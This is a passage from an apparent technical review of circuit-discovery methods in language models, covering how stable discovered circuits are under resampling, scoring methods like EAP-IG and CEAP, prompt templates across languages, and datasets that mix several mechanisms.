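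*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation, corruption, output measure and random seed. At a fixed circuit size, its measure of instability was 0.2746 for the discovered circuits and 0.4230 for a baseline of random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, even though they depend on the method.

### Small circuits and weak tests

Most of the Llama circuits in the settings table have fewer than 30 edges, so each replaced edge lowers the overlap considerably. But the circuits' small size is not enough to explain the bootstrap results. If the bootstrap circuits for Llama-Instruct were about as large as those in the table, an overlap of 0.34 on IOI means three or four of the seven edges changed, and 0.33 on the greater-than task means about eight of 16 did. For GPT-2 small on IOI, an overlap of 0.67 means about four of 20 edges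 changed.

The poor quality of the circuits is a more serious problem. In Llama-Instruct, the IOI circuits had an error of at least 0.69 under every setting, so they gave a different answer from the full model on more than two thirds of the inputs. We can learn little about how the model identifies the indirect object from disagreement between circuits this inaccurate.

This problem probably affects the other tasks too, even though the circuit error on the greater-than task is only about 0.20. All five settings that use a paired sentence have that same error, although their circuits share few edges. The same five settings all have an error of 0.69 on IOI and of 0.75 or 0.76 on subject-verb agreement. Probably so few edges stay clean that the answer depends almost entirely on the corrupted activations outside the circuit. The error would then mainly measure how often the corrupted run happens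 to give the same answer as the clean one. The same doubt applies to the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, which have an error of 0.10 to 0.14 under all the settings tested, even though one of them shares only one edge with the median circuit (an overlap of 0.042).

The GPT-2 circuits in the settings experiment have at most 21 edges, far fewer than the 325 to 650 (1 to 2%) that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. There is evidence that larger sets of edges are more stable. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with EAP and compared the top 1% across three subsets of the data. On average, 3.9% of the edges differed between two lists, an overlap of about 0.92. They summed absolute scores and did not require the edges to form a connected circuit, so the comparison with the bootstrap results is not exact. Still, it suggests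 that much of the instability comes from cutting the list off after a few edges.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations in the bootstrap table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, and its circuit in the settings experiment usually consists of one edge. The threshold is also much stricter for small circuits. A seven-edge circuit fails if one edge is replaced, while a 100-edge circuit can have 11 replaced and still pass. A bootstrap overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the circuit's size and a faithfulness score on which a nearly empty circuit would do badly.

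Unstable edges can also matter less than the overlap suggests. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma 2 2B to build steering vectors, which are added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits from two random draws of examples had overlaps of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The resulting steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions), and they changed the model's behaviour in about the same way. Each vector is an average over many features, so it hardly depends on which individual edges are in the circuit.

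### Conductance in place of integrated gradients

More accurate scores could reduce the share of the instability that comes from estimation. Wu and colleagues designed conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) with this aim. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted sentence to the clean one in K equal steps. Let a_k be an activation on the edge after k steps, and let g_k be the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. The two scores are

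EAP-IG: ((a_K − a_0) / K) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1})

CEAP: g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

An edge carries many activations, and its score is the sum of their scores. EAP-IG weights every slope equally, as if the activation moved the same distance in each step. CEAP multiplies each slope by the distance the activation moved in that step.

Wu and colleagues give a small example where this changes the ranking. Two edges contribute separately to an output, and the input moves in three steps.

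| Step | Edge 1: change in activation | Edge 1: slope | Edge 2: change in activation | Edge 2: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and edge 2 changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in each activation by the average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for edge 1 and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for edge 2. It therefore ranks edge 1 first, although edge 2 has the larger effect. Most of edge 1's movement happens in the second step, where it makes no difference to the output. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but their order is the same.)

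EAP-IG here lacks a property called additive order preservation, which applies when an output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another does, the first branch's score must have the larger absolute value. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has this property. Conductance adds up slope times movement along the whole path, which gives the total change in a branch's contribution, and patching that branch would measure the same change.

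The theorem covers only part of what happens in a transformer. The residual stream is a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly. Patching the edges outside a circuit also changes the path the activations follow, so scores from the original path can be wrong for the patched model. In line with this, Wu and colleagues found that CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

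Circuits found with CEAP were more stable across subsamples than those found with EAP-IG, or about as stable. Four subsamples of 1,000 were drawn from about 10,000 examples per task, a circuit was found for each, and the six pairwise overlaps were calculated. This was done separately for each template and for a range of circuit sizes, using two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

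This experiment is better evidence for CEAP's stability than the theorem is. A more accurate ranking is not necessarily more stable, since a scoring method that made the same mistake on every sample would also give stable circuits. Even exact effects would vary between inputs, and only more inputs can reduce the resulting sampling error.

### Larger datasets

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested how dataset size affects circuits in vision transformers. They corrupted images by replacing the main object with plausible background. To find a circuit, they patched the model's edges one at a time and removed those that made little difference to its preference for the right class. For each class of image, they found 20 circuits using 8 images each, 20 using 16 images each, and so on up to 128. The mean overlap between circuits for the same class rose steadily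 with the number of images.

They suggest that larger datasets help because they cover more of the variety within a class. Averaging alone would have a similar effect, since the standard error of a mean over 128 images is a quarter of that over 8.

With 128 images, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, and 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same work. That may be right, but the overlap was still rising between 64 and 128 images, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the disagreement. They also note that small differences in which edges a run selects can compound as the search continues.

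Combining many runs can also help. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between image-model circuits that each combine the results of 1,000 random deletions. However, more data or runs cannot correct a systematic error in the scores, and an edge whose effects cancel across inputs will have a mean effect of zero in a dataset of any size.

### Averaging over token positions

Effects can cancel even within one sentence. Standard EAP adds up an edge's scores at all token positions before averaging over sentences, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Adding up scores can also favour edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a larger effect at one. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions gets a total of 3 and ranks above an edge that scores 2 at one and 0 at the other.

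Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they compared a ranking that takes absolute values at each position with one that sums the scores across positions before taking the absolute value. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, against 3.9% between subsets of the data. To measure the second problem, they compared ranking by the sum of the absolute scores across positions with ranking by the largest absolute score. The top 1% then differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% between subsets. In this experiment, the treatment of token positions affected the ranking much more than the choice of sentences did.

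An alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats a component as a separate node at every token position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head takes information from earlier positions. This makes the graph much larger, with an average of about 593,000 edges for one set of IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. But the circuits can be much smaller, because an edge that matters at only one position no longer has to be included at all of them. On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were about as faithful. This does not show that they are more stable under resampling, since PEAP also has many more scores to rank.

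Averaging scores by position requires each position to have the same role in every sentence. The greater-than task meets this requirement because its prompts all have the same structure and length. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as the subject or the first name, and add up the scores within each span before averaging over sentences. Such a division, which they call a schema, can give "War" and "Black Plague" the same label although they differ in length.

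The choice of spans affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas, with or without information about which tokens most influenced the model under study. Without this information, the language model put all four digits of the start year in one span, although only the last two differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. With it, the language model separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema did, and the small circuits were more faithful.

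A schema also requires the spans to come in the same order in every sentence, but the indirect object is named first in some IOI sentences and second in others. Putting both names in one span would let one schema cover all the sentences, but would again mix the two names' scores. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two datasets and looked for a separate circuit in each.

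## Wording and templates

A template is a fixed sentence pattern whose slots take different words. A researcher can vary an IOI prompt such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" by changing the words in the slots, the pattern or the language.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New words in the same slots | "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" |
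| New sentence pattern | "While John and Mary were working at the store, John gave a drink to" |
| New language | "Cuando Juan y María fueron al restaurante, Juan le dio una bebida a" |

Changing the order of the names ("Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave …") also counts as a new pattern, because the answer now comes before the repeated name. A person would solve all these prompts the same way, but it is less clear whether a language model does.

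### An early test on the IOI circuit

In the templates that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, the recipient's name appears only once. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where it appears more than once. One variant repeats both names by adding "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times. A circuit that works by discarding the repeated name should fail on both variants.

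| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on both variants. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit gives the heads that detect repeated names a path from the second "John" but not from later occurrences of "Mary", because the original sentences named her only once. Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit therefore hides the repetition of "Mary", and the circuit discards "John" every time. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

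They then searched for a new circuit for each variant. Both new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original and added 10 or 20 edges from the extra occurrences of "Mary". These edges made the circuits worse at the task but closer to the model, with faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads when the prompt changes a little. But both variants only add a few words to the original sentence, so they provide little evidence about other sentence patterns. The pattern does seem to matter, since the model and the new circuit both did better when the recipient's name came first, and head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name appeared first.

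### One circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues compared a wider range of patterns, using 1,000 prompts written in different templates for each of the three standard tasks. For each prompt, they scored the edges with their CEAP method and extracted one circuit. They generally chose the circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. The models were GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

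Wu and colleagues found that the templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits from templates in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from templates in different groups had almost no overlap. The same two groups appeared when they compared the full rankings of edges, so the split does not depend on where they cut off the ranking.

The corrupted prompts may explain part of this split. The dataset has 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of them, the corrupted prompt changes the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents", so the information about grammatical number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, it changes an earlier word, and attention heads have to carry the information to that position. The circuits could therefore differ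 even if the model used the same components to turn number into a verb form.

The other two tasks give less clear evidence about sentence patterns. The greater-than dataset has only one pattern, and its "templates" seem to be the tens digits of the start year. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 form a continuum, so new words in the same slot can also shift the circuit, but gradually. On IOI, the circuits in GPT-2 small had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the model. The comparison is therefore between large circuits that still miss part of the behaviour.

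### Weight-sparse models

A model with fewer connections might have to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on the models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, whose training forces most weights to zero. These models write Python code, so the tasks were to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark and to predict what follows "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The table shows the average overlap between circuits from different templates.

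| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million, with half the activations allowed | 0.257 | 0.329 |

Sparsity does not reliably increase the overlap between the templates' circuits. When only the weights are sparse, the overlap rises as the number of non-zero weights falls. But the dense model in the table has a higher overlap than most of the sparse models, and its test loss is about the same as that of the sparse model with 3.7 million weights. Limiting the activations as well reduces the overlap.

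The rise in overlap among the sparse models is also ambiguous, because overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose too, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task. Wu and colleagues point out that a model with few weights may have to use the same components for many purposes. Two templates could then share edges even if the model handles them by different methods. Researchers would need to examine what the shared edges do to tell whether the method is also shared.

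### Tracing a prompt without a corrupted input

Every circuit in the agreement experiment depends on a corrupted prompt as well as on a template. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, remove this complication with a method called ACC++, which traces a single prompt and needs no corrupted version of it. The method explains why each attention head attends where it does. Before normalisation, the attention score from token d to token s is

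score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition of Ω, which splits it into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. ACC++ then works backwards from the answer:

1. It starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
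2. For an attention head among them, it takes a pair of tokens between which the head attends strongly.
3. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the directions in Ω. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
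5. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

The method still compares two runs, but the second is the same run with some signals removed, which is much like zero ablation in a few directions. It does not explain why an MLP block sent a signal, because it traces only attention further back.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They kept the prompts the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by their overlap, counting two edges as the same only if they also used the same direction.

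In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for prompts whose answer is the first name mentioned and one for prompts whose answer is the second. Wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with no consistent split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits showed some tendency to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. A list of templates that covers the important variation in one model may therefore miss it in another.

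The two GPT-2 groups share many components. Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, appears in the typical circuit of both, but the signals it receives at the last token point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". The same signal is strong in code where a variable a2 follows a1. When the answer is the first name, this signal would select the wrong person, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

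Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are only suggestive. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that distinguished strong examples from random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions or on any choice of corrupted prompt, so it is stronger evidence than the agreement experiment that the sentence pattern affects how a model finds the answer.

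Separate groups of prompts can still have very similar circuits. In Pythia-160M, the typical circuits for prompts with "working at the store" and prompts with "commuting to the station" are nearly the same. One difference is that head 4.5 also acts on the final "to" in the second wording, probably because "to" occurs twice there and the model has to distinguish the two occurrences.

### Four languages

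Franco and colleagues also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, mainly in the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped by language but not by name order.

Whether two prompts seem to share a circuit depends partly on the unit of comparison. Comparing heads alone would have suggested that the model does the same thing in every language. In Franco and colleagues' work on English IOI circuits, the templates separated better as the description became finer, from components to edges to edges with directions. The choice of unit also affected apparent circuit sharing when Li and Subramani compared heads and blocks with neurons.

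Circuits tended to differ more between languages that are less closely related. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with their syntactic distance and at 0.88 with their distance in the language family tree. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages give only six pairs, and three of these compare English with a Romance language, so much of the correlation could come from that one contrast.

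### Why paraphrased datasets looked stable

Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts had little effect, with circuits from paraphrased datasets overlapping by 0.799 on average. Wu and colleagues, however, cite the 2025 version of the Méloux paper for the claim that paraphrases can produce "dramatically different" circuits. The 2026 version describes circuits as more stable under paraphrasing than under bootstrap resampling.

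Some of the conflict comes from comparing different tasks. The near-zero overlap was for subject-verb agreement, a task whose prompts Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Their figure for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.89. But Wu and colleagues also found separate circuits for different IOI templates, so the difference in tasks doesn't fully explain the conflict.

Another difference is that Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before extracting a circuit, which removes much of the variation between sentences, whereas Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from every prompt. This alone would make Wu and colleagues' overlaps lower. But it would not produce two groups of agreement templates with high overlap within each group, so a real difference between the templates still needs explaining.

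Averaging can hide differences between prompt patterns if every dataset contains the same mix of them. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1.0 on prompts that name the answer first and 0 on prompts that name it second. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, its mean effect is 0.5. Paraphrasing every prompt without changing the name order leaves the mean at 0.5, and the edge keeps its place in the ranking. If a new dataset names the answer second in every prompt, the mean drops to 0 and the edge is no longer identified as part of the circuit.

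Franco and colleagues' findings support this explanation for GPT-2 small, where name order affects the IOI circuit much more than wording does. A paraphrase that keeps the balance of name orders should hardly change the average. The explanation remains untested, because Méloux and colleagues say little about how they paraphrased the prompts. If it is right, stability should be lower in Pythia-160M, which they did not test.

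The circuits also differ in size, but the effect of this is hard to predict. With their default settings, Méloux and colleagues obtained circuits of 1 to 26 edges, while those of Wu and colleagues had about 826 edges for agreement and 6,000 for IOI in GPT-2 small. All templates may share a few strong edges near the output, which would make small circuits look alike. But each replaced edge lowers the overlap more in a small circuit than in a large one. Neither paper compares templates over a range of circuit sizes, so neither shows how size affects overlap.

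Independent evidence indicates that averaged circuits tolerate paraphrasing. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate texts from 1 to 5. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data did. Only renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. They used position-aware patching and models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to small models or tiny circuits. But paraphrasing the instructions leaves the text to be judged unchanged, so it is a milder change than a new pattern for the whole prompt.

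A direct test would average the scores within each template, extract one circuit per template, and compare these circuits at several sizes. If they still hardly overlapped, the stability of paraphrased datasets would have to come from their mix of patterns.

### Whether a task can have a complete circuit

Wu and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their experiments. They argue that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task:

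1. People can express a task in an unlimited number of templates.
2. Models use different circuits for different templates.
3. A comprehensive circuit would have to cover all the templates.
4. Researchers can examine only some of them.
5. So researchers cannot identify a comprehensive circuit, and cannot rely on a partial one to steer the model's behaviour on templates they have not examined.

The unlimited number of templates matters only if new templates keep bringing new circuits. In GPT-2 small, 30 agreement templates fell into two groups, and so did 30 combinations of wording and name order on IOI. If most new templates join an existing group, a researcher can cover a task without listing every way to express it. If a researcher drew 100 templates at random from those people actually use, and all of them belonged to known groups, the researcher could conclude, with 95% confidence, that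 fewer than 3% of such templates fall outside those groups. However, the templates in these datasets are not a random sample of what people write. The groups in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B are also more numerous or less distinct, so the unlimited number of templates is a greater concern for those models.

The claim that models use different circuits for different templates relies largely on low edge overlap, which can have other causes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, 2026) reports that circuits found with common and rare words differed in their edges but carried out the same computation. The signals that head 9.9 receives are better evidence of a real difference, although the two circuits in that case also share a good deal. A model could use one circuit with a few alternative branches for the whole task, which is what Nainani and colleagues found on a small scale.

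A large enough circuit can easily cover every template, since the full model covers them all. The argument must therefore concern circuits small enough to be useful. A researcher could combine the circuits of all known groups and test whether the result is still small. Standard circuit discovery skips this step. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the standard method returns a single circuit without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way.

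The evidence about steering is the weakest part of the argument. It comes from the case described earlier, in which Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from a prompt about senators to "The teachers the parent", with "The teachers the parents" as the corrupted prompt, and got a score of −0.22. They interpret this score to mean that a patch intended to favour plural verbs made GPT-2 small favour singular ones.

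The paper's list of templates suggests a different reading of the −0.22 score. For a prompt like "The teachers the parent", the list gives singular verbs as correct, and the score is the probability of the correct forms minus that of the incorrect ones. If this prompt follows the list, the negative score means that the model favoured plural verbs.

The borrowed circuit's score of −0.22 may not mean that it pushed the model in the wrong direction. Everything outside the circuit had its activation from the corrupted prompt, which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that did nothing would have scored the same as the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt's score should be negative, but Wu and colleagues do not report it. If it was −0.5, the circuit recovered almost half of the behaviour. If it was −0.22, the circuit had no effect. The circuit lowered the score only if the corrupted prompt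 scored higher than −0.22.

Transfer in the other direction largely worked. On the prompt about the senators, the full model scored 0.35, the prompt's own circuit 0.34 and the circuit from the other prompt 0.26. The circuit from the other template therefore reproduced most of the behaviour, even though the two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share only about 164. This also counts against the idea that the position of the changed word fully explains the two groups of agreement templates. A circuit found by changing the last word should have little need for heads that carry information from earlier words, yet this one largely worked on a prompt that requires them.

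*CircuitSteer* provides further evidence that edge overlap predicts steering poorly, although it varied the contrasting prompts rather than the templates. For toxic text, replacing the contrasting prompts with unrelated web text reduced the edge overlap to 0.07. The steering vectors remained fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, and still changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction. For sycophancy, where the target prompts are multiple-choice questions, contrasting prompts without that format produced no steering effect.

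The more cautious claim, that a circuit found on some templates may not hold for others, is more convincing. Wu and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust an intervention by how similar the templates' circuits are. They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have a complete circuit by definition, but nobody could tell from the wording alone which task a new prompt belonged to.

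## Datasets that mix several mechanisms

Researchers who average edge scores over a dataset and extract one circuit assume that the model processes every example in the same way. Neither the procedure nor a high faithfulness score tests this assumption. Suppose a model uses edges A and B on half of the examples and edges C and D on the other half. If each edge has an effect of 1 on its own half and 0 on the other, all four have a mean effect of 0.5. A circuit of four edges will contain all of them and reproduce the model's answer every time, although the model never uses more than two of them at once. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, and keeping edges that an example does not need usually does not lower the score.

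### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built such datasets deliberately in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their four tasks were IOI, addition ("10 + 50 ="), sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity binding prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, such as some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box D contains the".

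For each pair of tasks, they made a discovery set of 600 prompts for each task and a mixed set with 300 prompts from each. They used EAP-IG on each set to extract a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task. The table shows the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Discovery set | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
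|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit from the mixed data works on both. It does better on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone. A researcher who saw only the scores of 0.92 and 0.70 could not tell that the data mixed two tasks with different circuits.

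Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines parts of two mechanisms rather than representing a new mechanism common to both tasks. The 2% figure supports this reading, but edge overlap is a poor predictor of how well a circuit performs a task. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it does addition equally well. When Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with EAP, the mixed circuit contained 73% of the binding circuit's edges but scored only 0.08 on binding.

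That failure with EAP also shows that mixing does not always produce a circuit that works for both tasks. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With EAP, the pattern held in seven of nine combinations. Exact patching is too slow for the larger models, but in GPT-2 small it gave a mixed circuit that scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion. The circuit for IOI alone scored 0.14 on sequence completion, and the circuit for sequence completion alone scored −0.15 on IOI.

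### Small groups of examples

Averaging over a mixed dataset can also leave a mechanism out of the circuit. Rai and colleagues varied the share of IOI prompts in the mixture for GPT-2 small. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it matched its faithfulness. If the model uses a mechanism on only 1% of examples, the circuit might omit it, and the omission would hardly lower the average faithfulness.

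The prompts that the model gets wrong are one such group. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether IOI circuits choose the same name as GPT-2 small. The hand-made circuit of Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. It agreed on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model got wrong, because it usually gave the right answer to them. The model made only 225 errors on the 26,000 test prompts, so they had little influence on the average.

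The model is nearly undecided on many of the prompts it gets wrong, and a slightly inaccurate circuit will often reverse such answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap shrank on some science exam questions but remained in all their IOI tests. They then added attention heads to the circuit at 63 combinations of head and token position. The share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In the two cases they traced, the added heads changed what the Name Movers attended to. The model's errors on those prompts therefore seem to come from extra influences on the known mechanism rather than a separate one.

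A group of prompts can also be defined by its content. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. For the IOI circuit, they found that these prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their dataset had only eight possible objects, so other words might cause similar failures. The greater-than circuit, by contrast, gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

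### Variants of a single task

Researchers routinely combine different versions of one task in a dataset, though few would combine addition and entity binding by accident. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, each with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. They compared two variants only if these differed in a single respect, such as list length or the order of two names.

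Let f(C_i, D_j) be the faithfulness of the circuit from variant i on the test prompts of variant j. The shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

which compares the borrowed circuit with the variant's own. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the difference that resampling the test prompts could produce. The table counts pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model does poorly.

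| Task | What differs between variants | Variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Number or order of names, filler sentence, passive voice, "Person X" in place of a name | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Length of the list, position of the object asked about, punctuation, colours in place of letters | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | Two or three numbers, symbols or words, phrasing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
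| Sequence completion | How much of the sequence the model must match | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Transfer worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs, but 101 of those 136 come from entity binding in two models, so the total mostly describes that task. A very small loss of faithfulness can also count as a failure. For the addition task, no circuit lost more than about 0.03 faithfulness on another variant, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because faithfulness varies so little between samples.

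The largest differences are between circuits for objects at different positions in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight-object lists, the eighth-object circuit scores 0.93 on questions about the eighth object, while the first-object circuit scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on first-object questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The edge overlap between circuits falls steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Rai and colleagues report that transfer weakens in the same way, but the first-object circuit still scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh objects. It scores much lower only on the eighth, where the circuits for the second, third and fifth objects also score below 0.4. This suggests that the model processes the last object differently,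 perhaps because it comes immediately before the question.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three compare the eighth object with an earlier one. Three more, one per model, compare IOI prompts with ordinary names and prompts with labels such as "Person X". The last compares IOI prompts with three names and prompts with a filler sentence. Edge overlaps for these pairs range from 0.30 to 0.48. But the failures are much milder than those between addition and entity binding. Of the 14 transfers, 13 still have a faithfulness above 0.5.

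### Reading a one-way transfer

Transfer between the first and eighth objects works in only one direction. The circuit for the eighth object scores 1.22 on questions about the first, while the first object's own circuit scores 0.80. Rai and colleagues mention two explanations for such results. The model may have a broader mechanism for the eighth object that includes everything it needs for the first. Or the two mechanisms may overlap only in part, and the edges missing from one circuit may matter much more than those missing from the other. Testing the shared edges alone would help decide between them. If the broader mechanism includes the narrower one, the shared edges should be enough for questions about the first object.

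One circuit may also be better than the other overall. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the subject first scores higher on all seven IOI variants than the circuit found on prompts with a filler sentence. Even on the filler prompts, the subject-first circuit scores 0.89 and the filler circuit 0.56. Such a difference in quality will make one circuit seem to transfer more widely than the other, even if the model processes all the prompts alike.

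The threshold for a failed transfer does not rule this out, because it accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts have an edge overlap of only 0.58. The paper does not report transfer scores for such pairs, which would show how often transfer fails when only the discovery sample changes. Scores above 1 also make transfer look better than it is, because a circuit is penalised for falling short of the model but not for overshooting it. On questions about the first object, the borrowed circuit overshoots by 0.22 and the variant's own circuit falls short by 0.20.

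A circuit can transfer between two prompt variants even if the model uses different mechanisms for them, because a circuit retains whole edges, whatever information they carry. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the subject first scores 0.55 on prompts that name the answer first, almost as high as the circuit found on those prompts (0.59). Yet Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 receives roughly opposite signals in the two kinds of prompt.

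### Clustering examples before finding circuits

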